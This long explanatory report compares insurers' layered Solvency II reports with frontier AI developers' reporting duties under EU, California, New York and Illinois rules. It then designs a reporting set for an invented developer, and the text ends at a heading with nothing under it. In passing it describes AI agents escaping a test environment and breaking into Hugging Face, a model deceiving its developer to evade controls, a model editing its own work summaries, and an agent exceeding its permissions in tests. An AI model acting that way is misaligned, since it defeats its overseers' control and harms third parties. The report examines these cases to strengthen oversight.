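Until the reform, the RSR had to follow the structure of the SFCR. One complaint was that this made the public report too much like a supervisory one. The shared structure also did not suit supervisors particularly well, because insurers had to fit their plans and internal findings into the outline of a public document.

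The amended Annex XX outlines the two parts of the SFCR in Section A and the RSR in Section B. The policyholder part has four short sections, and the professional part no longer has headings for internal control, internal audit or the actuarial function. Even so, 21 of the professional part's 23 numbered subheadings also appear among the RSR's 28, so someone checking the two documents can compare most of them section by section.

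The numbers do not always match, however:

| Number | Professional part of the SFCR | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| B.2 | Outsourcing | Fitness and propriety of key people |
| D.4 | Standard formula and internal model | Liquidity risks and risk concentrations |
| D.5 | Liquidity risks and risk concentrations | Off-balance-sheet exposures |
| D.8 | Overall solvency needs | Risk sensitivities |

One of the two sections numbered D.8 covers Lowland's overall solvency needs and the other covers its stress tests, so it is safer for a reviewer to match sections by subject than by number.

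The quantitative templates help to keep the figures consistent. Under Article 304, they add detail to both the SFCR and the RSR, and insurers publish some of the tables in the professional part. EIOPA revised the public and supervisory templates together, according to Mondaq. If Lowland fills in both sets from the same calculation, its own funds will be 180 in each. Lowland uses its own methods to calculate its overall solvency needs of 130 and its stressed ratio of 96 per cent, so its staff have to check those figures against the other reports themselves.

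### Lowland's figures in every report

Assume that all of Lowland's own funds count towards both capital requirements. Then:

- SCR ratio = 180 / 100 = 180 per cent
- MCR ratio = 180 / 40 = 450 per cent
- own funds / overall solvency needs = 180 / 130 = 138 per cent
- stressed SCR ratio = 115 / 120 = 96 per cent, a shortfall of 5

If the formula still leaves out 30 of flood risk in the second year, Lowland's overall needs are 150, and its stressed own funds cover only 77 per cent of them.

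| Information | Policyholder part | Professional part | Supervisor's confidential reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratios of 180 and 450 per cent | Both, with the amounts for two years | Both, with own funds by tier | Detailed figures in the templates |
| Flood risk | The risk and the reinsurance, in plain words | Concentration, reinsurance and gap in the SCR | The missing 30, in the ORSA report |
| Overall needs of 130 | No amount; needs above the SCR | Method; the amount is optional | Amount, compared with the SCR and own funds |
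| Stressed ratio of 96 per cent | Nothing | Perhaps the effect of separate losses | Full test in the ORSA report; own funds of 115 in the RSR |
| Growth plan | Nothing | General objectives for capital and the planning horizon | Strategy and projections in the RSR |
| Name of the cloud company | Nothing | A statement that Lowland has withheld it | The name, in the RSR |

A customer learns that Lowland has much more capital than the law requires and that floods are its main danger. An analyst also learns that the SCR is too low for Lowland's risks, and can estimate what a flood would cost. Only the supervisor learns that, under the growth plan, a bad two years would cause Lowland to breach its SCR.

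If Lowland's own funds do fall to 115 against an SCR of 120, it must explain the breach publicly in the policyholder part. By then, customers may have renewed their policies twice without knowing that Lowland had foreseen a possible breach. If the supervisor persuades Lowland to grow more slowly, the breach may never happen and customers may never need to know.

### How the reports come apart, and how to check them

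Duplicated information usually causes trouble when it changes. Suppose Lowland's staff copy the same page on floods into every report. In February the company buys more reinsurance, and they update the RSR but forget the SFCR, which still describes the old contract. It would have helped to keep a list of the main facts, showing each fact's current wording or figure, its date, the person responsible and every document that uses it. When a contract changes, the person responsible can then see which documents need correcting.

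Two reports can give different figures without contradicting each other. If Lowland performed its ORSA with figures from June, it may report own funds of 172 there and 180 in the SFCR, and both can be correct. Readers can tell this only if each figure has a date. It would be a real contradiction if Lowland stated in the SFCR that reinsurance fully protects it against floods, when its stress test shows that a flood would cost it 45 after reinsurance.

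Reassuring language is harder to catch because every figure may be accurate. One example is "We hold almost twice the capital we need." Lowland holds almost twice the capital that the law requires, but only 38 per cent more than its own estimate of what it needs. A reviewer can find such sentences by marking every comparison and every word such as "strong", "safe" or "comfortable" in the policyholder part, then looking for the evidence in the confidential reports. Lowland could replace the sentence with "We hold 80 per cent more capital than the law requires, but a severe flood would use up a large part of it."

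It also helps if the reviewer works in the other direction, listing the most worrying findings in the ORSA report and the RSR and noting where the public can read about the risk behind each one. For the stressed ratio of 96 per cent, the reviewer would cite the passages on floods and share prices, and note that the growth plan is confidential. For the untested backups, the reviewer might note that they do not affect any published figure. The insurer needs to reconsider any omission whose only explanation is that the finding looks bad.

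Directors should see the completed list when they approve the reports. A supervisor has all the documents and can compare them. Analysts can only compare the SFCR with earlier editions and other companies' reports.

These checks reveal disagreements between documents, but not errors that all the documents share. If Lowland had never compared its flood risk with the standard formula, every report would give the ratio as 180 per cent and none would mention the missing 30. A supervisor is more likely to find such an error by comparing Lowland's flood estimates with those of other insurers in the same districts.

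## What frontier AI developers now report to governments and to the public

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have no common reporting rules like those that let supervisors compare EU insurers' flood estimates. The largest developers report under an EU law and a voluntary code attached to it, the laws of up to three American states, and their own policies, and no authority receives everything they report.

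### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act sets basic duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for models with *systemic risk*, which is risk specific to the most advanced models that could have a significant impact across the EU. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, document and report serious incidents, and protect it against theft and cyberattacks.

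These duties are binding, but the Act does not specify what a risk report should look like. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is optional. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and other companies must show this in some other way. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

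The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The Code's safety and security chapter creates two main reports, the Framework and the Model Report. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the chapter in full. Both reports go to the AI Office, which supervises model providers for the Commission. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to comply. They warned that the 10²⁵ threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, and wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

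### The Framework and the Model Report

In the *Framework*, a company describes how it manages systemic risk across all its models. It defines risk tiers, mainly by what a model can do, and outlines the safeguards it would need at each tier. For example, a tier for biological risk might begin where a model gives real help to someone with no scientific training. The company also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached. It must give the AI Office unredacted access to the Framework, and to every update, within five business days of approving it.

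The *Model Report* usually covers a single model. Among other things, it contains:

- the reasons why the company considers the risks acceptable, including its safety margins, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
- an account of how the company decided to proceed, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision;
- the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each;
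- the safeguards and, for those that limit the model's behaviour, their limitations;
- a high-level description of how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months;
- available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows.

The first item resembles an insurer's reverse stress test, because the company has to work out what would prove its argument wrong. A company might write that its argument depends on a filter that blocks questions about pathogens, and that the argument would fail if users found a reliable way around the filter.

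Five random samples are too few to detect rare behaviour reliably. If a model misbehaves in 1 run out of 100, the chance that five random samples include such a run is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 per cent. With 300 samples, the chance is about 95 per cent. The company must also submit any run that materially affects how it understands a risk, and the AI Office can ask for more random samples. Routine requests for more would be sensible for the most dangerous capabilities.

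Suppose a developer notifies the Commission on 1 March 2027 that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, and plans to release it on 1 April. The dates would be as follows:

- *18 March:* the developer must have approved its Framework, because the Code requires this at least two weeks before release.
- *25 March:* the AI Office must have access to the Framework.
- *1 April:* the Model Report is due. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later, on 22 April.
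- *Early October:* the developer owes an updated report if the model is still among its most capable on the market.

The developer can skip the six-monthly update if the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. It must update the report sooner if something materially undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable, such as a serious incident or a near miss. If the developer plans to change the model itself, it must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the change.

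The AI Office reads a developer's Model Report but does not approve the release, so millions of people may be using the model before the Office finishes reading. A model that the company uses only internally generally needs no report, because the report is due when the model goes on the market. A developer could therefore use a model to write code for its successor for six months before the AI Office received a report on the first model, though that report would have to describe this use.

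Companies must also check at least once a year whether they have followed their own Framework, and record any failures and the reasons for them. The Code requires them to send the AI Office the Framework and its updates, but the AI Office has to ask for this assessment, much as an insurance supervisor has to ask for the record of how the board challenged an ORSA.

An insurer's board must approve its reports, whereas the Code requires only the approvals that the company's own procedures call for. A developer that wants its reports to carry the same authority as an insurer's could still have its board approve them. The Code also requires companies to divide up responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this requirement by drawing on other safety-critical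 industries, and includes a detailed checklist.

### What the public sees of the European reports

Signatories publish summaries of the Framework and the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A Model Report summary must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the safeguards. Signatories may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make their safeguards less effective if published. They need not publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer.

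The Code's requirement to publish a summary is much weaker than an insurer's duty to publish an SFCR every year. The company is the first to judge whether publication is necessary, and the Code sets no deadline and does not require the company to indicate what it removed. A reader who finds nothing about cyberattacks in a summary can't tell whether the company found no risk or deleted the passage.

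The public also gets information from outside evaluators. Signatories must give an adequate number of these evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. Signatories may not normally delay publication of an evaluator's findings by more than 30 business days, but they can delay it longer if publication would materially increase the risk.

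Article 78 of the AI Act covers the confidential versions. It requires the Commission and others who apply the Act to protect information they obtain, including trade secrets. Like the secrecy rules for insurance supervisors, this duty binds the authority, not the company.

### The Commission's first requests for information

In May 2026, the Commission still depended on companies' goodwill for access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without obtaining access, while OpenAI had volunteered access to one of its models. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers under Article 91 and evaluate a model itself under Article 92. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled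 in extreme cases, and that it is building its own secure test environments. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission first used these powers in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In one, the Commission asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Some press reports seem to merge the two. Arab48, for example, wrote in October that the Commission was reviewing answers about safety and security from more than 30 companies.

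Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reports that the safety requests covered how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they follow up evaluators' recommendations. A signatory to the Code should already have described most of this in its Model Report. A company that hasn't signed may have to explain its safety measures to the Commission in writing for the first time.

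Sources disagree about the date and legal force of the requests. Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, a Saturday, which may be the date of the announcement. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) quotes a post that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, wrote that weekend.

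Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, but Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, although it can be fined for a misleading reply. Mondaq does not apply this distinction to general-purpose models. Article 91 lets the Commission require information about those models, and Article 101 provides for fines if a provider fails to comply, so a provider would be unwise to treat the title as permission not to answer. The requests can lead to a formal investigation, but they do not prove that any company has broken the law.

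### California's public reports and confidential summaries

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Most of the duties fall on *large* frontier developers, whose group revenues exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The law (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) concerns *catastrophic risk*, which is roughly a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes committed without human oversight, or a model that evades control.

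A large developer must publish a *frontier AI framework* on its website. The framework explains how the developer defines dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the risks of internal use. The developer reviews the framework every year and must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A single document can address much of what both California and the EU require, as METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025).

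The second public document is a *transparency report*, which a developer must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer only has to give basic facts, such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which third parties took part. It may include all this in a *system card*, the longer document that developers often publish with a new model.

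SB 53 requires more reporting on internal use than the EU Code does. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the Office in writing, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The Office must ensure that only staff who need the information can see the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law.

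These summaries could warn the state about a model months before its release. But the Act does not give the Office power to demand the assessment behind a summary, and the only documents it explicitly requires the Office to review are incident reports. If a developer wrote that it had tested an unreleased model for attempts to evade monitoring and found the risk low, the Office would not know how many tests the developer ran or what the model did in them, unless the developer chose to say. An insurance supervisor routinely receives the methods and main assumptions behind an insurer's risk assessment.

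Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This is stricter than the EU Code, because readers learn that something is missing. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to send the unredacted text to the state, so the redacted information stays with the company unless California's Attorney General obtains it in an investigation. An insurer, by contrast, has to include most of what it withholds from the public in its RSR.

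The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Large developers must follow their own published frameworks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is very little for the biggest companies. By comparison, the EU's maximum fine for a developer with revenues of $20 billion would be $600 million.

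### New York's new office and Illinois' audits

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the same framework and transparency reports as SB 53 and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Large developers will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's insurers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the department has broad powers to make rules and enforce the law. The department could use these powers to ask for more detail than California receives, and its experience with confidential insurance reports should help it do so.

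The original version of the RAISE Act came closer to Solvency II. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), it would have required developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division, hire an independent auditor every year, and publish a redacted summary of the audit. New York then amended the Act to align it with California's SB 53, and dropped the audit. California had also considered annual audits from 2030 in an earlier draft of SB 53, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

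Illinois is the first state to require such audits. Its SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law in July 2026. Large developers must be audited annually starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Most other provisions apply from 2027, although Wilson Sonsini says the framework provisions also start in 2028.

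The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report, which also go to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General, according to the technology distributor Carahsoft. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The auditor checks whether the developer complies with its own framework. If the framework promises that staff will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before release, the auditor can verify that they ran the tests, but this doesn't establish that the tests were difficult enough to find a dangerous ability. A developer may also pass more easily with a vague framework than with a precise one. The usual insurance audit is narrow too, but the auditor checks the insurer's figures against rules that the insurer did not write.

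All three state laws require developers to send officials incident reports and their assessments of catastrophic risk (DLA Piper, 2026).

### Reporting incidents

Incident reports have shorter deadlines than the other documents, and the deadlines differ by jurisdiction.

| Regime | Who receives the report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm |
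| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours |

All three states also require developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In California and Illinois, the developer sends this report to a suitable authority, such as the police.

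California's incident form asks for the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use. The EU Code requires more detail. The company's first report covers the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the company's response. The company must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report analyzing the causes within 60 days of resolving it.

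The definitions of a reportable incident matter even more than the deadlines. Suppose a model escapes from a test environment, breaks into another company's computers and causes $5 million in damage, but nobody is hurt. Under the EU Code, this is probably a serious cybersecurity breach, so the developer would have five days to report it after learning that its model was involved. Under California's rules, loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and the damage is far below the $1 billion threshold. The developer would have to report the break-in only if the model had also deceived the developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

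Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act, according to a story linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

Incident reports are mostly confidential. California exempts them from its public records law but may share them with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. From 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information. Illinois will publish a similar report, which must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. If only a few developers have incidents in a year,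 readers may be able to guess which company an anonymous entry describes, so the state may have to remove most of the useful detail.

### What companies publish under their own policies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. Version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026 and relies on *Risk Reports*, in which Anthropic assesses the risks from its models. When it announced this version, Anthropic committed to publishing a report every three to six months and to having outside experts review the reports in certain circumstances, with unredacted or minimally redacted access. Unlike a system card, a report on a fixed schedule can cover what has changed since a model's release.

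The reviewers' access partly solves the problem of redactions, because someone outside the company can judge whether the redacted passages support its conclusions. But Anthropic can change its policy. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the same revision had dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Insurers cannot change their ORSA obligations, which are set by law in Article 45 of the Solvency II Directive.

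OpenAI publishes a system card when it releases a major model. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) describes the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, which it did as a precaution. A system card can serve as the transparency report under SB 53. California does not receive a fuller version, but the AI Office should receive a nearly unredacted Model Report if OpenAI releases the model in the EU.

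In August 2026, OpenAI also published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack. METR published its own investigation at the same time and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The two reports gave the public far more information than an anonymised annual summary would. No law described here required OpenAI to publish its report, so the public can't count on a similar one after the next incident.

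Two promises from September 2026 could give outsiders more access. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to *embedded third-party evaluators*, independent experts who work inside a developer. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could notice a problem between reports, much as a supervisor's inspectors can when they visit an insurer. How much this helps depends on what the evaluators may see, whether the developer can dismiss them, and whom they may tell. An evaluator who can report a serious problem only to the developer's management is closer to an internal auditor than to a supervisor.

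On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures resemble parts of Solvency II's governance rules, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

### The AI documents beside their insurance counterparts

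The table lists the nearest match for each document, although some matches are loose. The second column shows who outside the company routinely sees the full version.

| AI document or arrangement | Who sees the full version | Nearest Solvency II counterpart | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework under the EU Code | AI Office | Governance sections of the RSR | The yearly check on whether the company followed it goes to the AI Office only on request |
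| Model Report | AI Office, except for national security redactions | ORSA supervisory report | Due at release, so it generally misses models in internal use only; no duty of board approval |
| Published summaries under the EU Code | Same readers as for the full documents | SFCR | Publication only if "necessary"; no deadline; no separate part for laypeople |
| California's framework and transparency report | Nobody | SFCR | Redacted information does not move to a confidential report |
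| California's internal-use summaries | Office of Emergency Services sees the summary only | ORSA supervisory report | No duty to include methods or assumptions; no power to demand the full assessment |
| Incident reports | AI Office or state authorities | Notices to the supervisor; updated SFCR | States' definitions exclude many incidents; no duty to publish an account |
| Illinois audit from 2028 | The auditor | Audit of the solvency balance sheet | Measures the developer against its own framework |
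| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Outside reviewers, in certain circumstances | ORSA supervisory report and SFCR | Anthropic can change the policy |
| OpenAI's system cards | No separate full version required in California | Professional part of the SFCR | Mostly describe a model at release |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators, as far as the developer allows | Supervisor's inspections | Voluntary; no legal power to demand information |
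| White House accord | No reporting duty that a court can enforce | Board and audit requirements | Voluntary |
| No equivalent | – | Quantitative templates | No standard data for comparing developers |

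## Drawing up layered reports for a frontier AI developer

No AI law requires a full set of layered reports, so a developer that wanted to report as insurers do would have to design most of the documents itself. Marram, a company invented for this example, trains frontier models. For months before each release, its staff use the new model as an *agent*, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision. Marram reports to an AI supervisor, an authority with roughly the powers of the EU AI Office.

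### Five documents and who approves them

| Report | Readers | Approver | Regular timing | Events that require an extra edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal risk assessment | Board and relevant staff | Board | Every three months | A major change in a model's abilities, tools or permissions; a serious incident; a failed safeguard |
| Supervisor's version | AI supervisor | Board | Two weeks after each internal assessment | The same events |
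| Regular supervisory report | AI supervisor | Board | Yearly, with data tables every quarter | A material change in plans, governance or security |
| Public technical report | Researchers, journalists, business customers | Board | Every six months and at each major release | A development that makes the last edition misleading |
| Public summary | Anyone | Board | With each technical report | The same development |

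The *internal risk assessment* corresponds to the ORSA and covers every model that Marram's staff use, released or not. It should contain:

- what each model could do if its safeguards failed;
- the tests staff ran, with the number of runs and failures in each;
- the evidence that the safeguards work, and the findings that would prove this wrong;
- the models Marram expects to train in the next year and the safeguards they will need;
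- objections from staff who disagree with the conclusions.

A yearly assessment can be enough for an insurer because its risks usually change slowly, but Marram could give its agents a new set of tools in an afternoon. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that independent evaluators work inside developers continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Three months seems a sensible interval for Marram's own assessment too. The paper also lists events that can invalidate an earlier assessment, such as a large gain in capability, wider access to tools, or a change to monitoring or agents' permissions. When Marram controls such a change, it should reassess its risks beforehand, as an insurer does before buying a competitor.

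The *supervisor's version* gives the same figures, date and conclusions as the internal one. It follows Article 306 by covering results, methods and assumptions, and it also includes the record of how the board challenged the assessment. An AI supervisor needs this record more than an insurance supervisor does because it has no solvency ratio to look at.

In the *regular supervisory report*, Marram describes its operations and plans, including security failures, audit findings, any recommendations from outside evaluators that it has not carried out, and its plans for computing power and new models. Marram should state whether bonuses depend on release dates, because such bonuses give staff a reason to rush the tests. It should also compare its past forecasts of when models would reach dangerous abilities with what happened. The UK has abolished the equivalent report for insurers, but an AI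 supervisor would have no other regular source for most of this information.

The *public technical report* covers test methods and results, safeguards and their limits, governance, and incidents since the last edition. Marram marks each omission, gives the reason, and includes the omitted text in its next report to the supervisor.

The *public summary* is at most two pages long and covers how Marram's AI could harm people, what has gone wrong since the last summary, what the company has changed, and whom a reader can contact.

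Incident notices are separate from this set of reports. A board may not meet for weeks, so the senior employee responsible for safety should be able to send a notice on their own authority.

### How the set compares with published proposals

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) set out an early plan for giving different readers different information about AI risk. At the time, developers had to report to the federal government under an order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

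Kolt and colleagues sort information by subject. Details of training, hardware and planned uses go only to governments, while risks, incidents and safeguards also go to independent experts and other developers. Developers receive information only if they contribute some. The general public does not receive any of this information.

The paper acknowledges that sorting by subject makes it unclear who should receive a method of making a model behave as intended, since such a method is both part of the model's training and a safeguard. Marram avoids much of this problem by sorting by depth, so that every reader learns of the same risk in a different amount of detail. But its five reports do not include a way to warn competitors. If other companies' agents share a weakness with Marram's, a public report every six months is too slow and probably too vague. Marram should join an exchange like the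 one in the 2024 paper, or ask the supervisor to pass on a warning without naming Marram.

More recent work comes closer to layering reports by audience. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports on a workshop whose participants supported sharing general insights widely and reserving detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. Some wanted the level of detail to depend on the reader's security clearance or legal mandate. Participants also thought that the structure of a risk model is often more useful than its numbers, which can be more sensitive and may not apply elsewhere. Marram could therefore publish a chain of events it fears, in which an agent exceeds its permissions, the monitoring misses this, and the agent damages another company's system. It would give the estimated probability of each step only to the supervisor. Withholding the numbers wouldn't work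 for test results, because outsiders need them to judge a claim about a test.

Public reporting on an outside evaluation can range from nothing, to a statement that a review took place, to a summary, to a detailed account. Charnock and colleagues recommend the detailed account. They would let the developer redact narrowly defined sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluator would state whether a redaction affects the conclusions. Marram's board approves the company's own technical report, so readers also need a report that the board can't edit, and the two should appear together.

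Companies' own promises are looser than Marram's rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's commitment to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for releasing a model. OpenAI may redact or summarise these disclosures to protect intellectual property or safety. The quoted passage does not commit it to sharing the missing details with anyone else, whereas under Marram's rules they would go to the supervisor.

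### One finding in five versions

Suppose Marram tests an agent in 200 runs and it acts outside its permissions in 4 of them. Engineers make a fix, repeat the test, and find 1 such run in 200. The exact binomial method, which assumes that the runs are independent, gives these intervals:

| | Violations | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 4 of 200 | 2.0% | 0.5% to 5.0% |
| After the fix | 1 of 200 | 0.5% | 0.01% to 2.8% |

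The fix may well have helped, but the evidence is weak. If it had no effect, at least four of the five violations would still fall in the first 200 of the 400 runs by chance about 19 per cent of the time. The evidence would be much stronger with 2,000 runs in each set and the same rates, because the intervals would then be 1.4 to 2.7 per cent and 0.2 to 0.9 per cent.

Even a low rate matters if staff use the agent often. At 10,000 tasks a day, a rate of 0.5 per cent means 50 violations a day. The interval gives a range of about 1 to 275 a day, assuming real tasks resemble the tests.

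| Report | What it should contain about the finding |
|---|---|
| Internal risk assessment | Both rates and intervals, the seriousness of each violation, the daily estimate, and a choice for the board: restrict the agent until staff have run more tests, or accept the risk |
| Supervisor's version | The same figures, the design of the test, whether engineers developed the fix on the same tasks, the board's decision and any dissent |
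| Regular supervisory report | Why earlier checks missed the problem, which other systems share it, plans to use the agent more widely, and whether later tests confirmed the fix |
| Public technical report | Both rates and intervals, the kinds of task, the seriousness of the violations and the limits of the test, without details that would help someone cause a violation |
| Public summary | The result in plain words, and what Marram did about it |

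The summary could read: "In 4 of 200 test attempts, our AI agent did something it was not allowed to do. After we changed the agent, this happened in 1 of 200 attempts. We have not run enough tests to be sure that the change worked, so we have limited what the agent can do."

Marram could also write that it had cut unauthorised actions by 75 per cent. The arithmetic is correct, but most readers would conclude that the company had nearly solved the problem. An agent that opens the wrong internal file and one that alters another company's website also count equally towards the rate, so every version of the report has to describe how serious the violations were.

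Real disclosures often omit the number of runs. In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of unintended behaviour by its models. In one, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company had found 27 cases in which a model edited the summaries it used to continue its work. Outsiders cannot calculate a rate without knowing how many summaries OpenAI checked. OpenAI warned that the reports do not reflect how often such behaviour occurs.

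### Whether a supervisor could read the reports and act on them

Insurance supervisors have long experience with actuarial reports and can compare many companies. An AI supervisor has neither advantage, and the developer's staff will nearly always know the model better than the supervisor does. Kolt and colleagues want a government recipient to have four qualities: secure handling of information, technical competence, the resources and authority to respond, and independence. They expect that building this combination will take governments significant time and talent.

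However, a supervisor can challenge a report without repeating the developer's work. Someone who knows basic statistics could ask Marram why it stopped at 200 runs. Supervisors also have few developers to oversee. If the AI Office's safety unit had the staff that the Code's lead drafters wanted, it would have roughly 7 to 20 people for each company the drafters expected to comply.

The supervisor could rely on outside evaluators working inside the developer for deeper checks. Early trials suggest this can work but that access matters a great deal. According to Charnock and colleagues, one METR employee spent three weeks examining part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. They could not query the model involved and had to leave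 much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

A supervisor may understand a report and still be unable to act on it. An insurance supervisor can ultimately withdraw an insurer's licence. The EU can act against a released model, but much of Marram's risk comes from models it has not released. California's office mainly collects summaries. A developer could reasonably ask why it should write a frank report for an authority that cannot act on it.

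A report can still change what the company does, because directors who have approved it cannot later claim ignorance. Escalation inside the company also helps. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators' findings to go to a senior employee responsible for safety, serious or unresolved concerns to go to the board or another oversight body, and the worst concerns to go to government if nothing else has worked. This is a poor substitute for legal power, because every step but the last depends on the company. Before a government asks for the full set of reports, it should at least be able to demand the evidence behind a report, require a plan with dates, and suspend an agent's access to outside systems.

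### Secrecy and liability

Marram has good reason to hesitate to share its assessment with the supervisor, even if the supervisor's staff are legally bound to secrecy. A leaked ORSA could embarrass an insurer or help its competitors, but an attacker could use a leaked assessment from Marram to find where its safeguards are weakest.

The supervisor can reduce this risk by receiving less information. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers share information about dangerous capabilities with only some parts of government, so a biosecurity agency might read about pathogens and a cybersecurity agency about hacking. Marram could also let the supervisor's staff read the most sensitive passages on its premises without taking copies. Marram would then state in its report that these passages exist, what they cover, and who has read them.

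Secrecy rules may not protect Marram from lawsuits. Once a company shares board minutes or incident reports, a court may be able to compel their disclosure. The 2024 paper and participants in the 2026 workshop favour *safe harbours*, rules that protect a company from certain legal consequences of reporting. Without them, a legal duty to disclose test results could discourage developers from testing thoroughly. A safe harbour should protect only the act of reporting. If Marram's agent damages a hospital's records, the hospital should still be able to claim compensation, whether or not Marram reported the damage.

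### A common measure and a fixed list of contents

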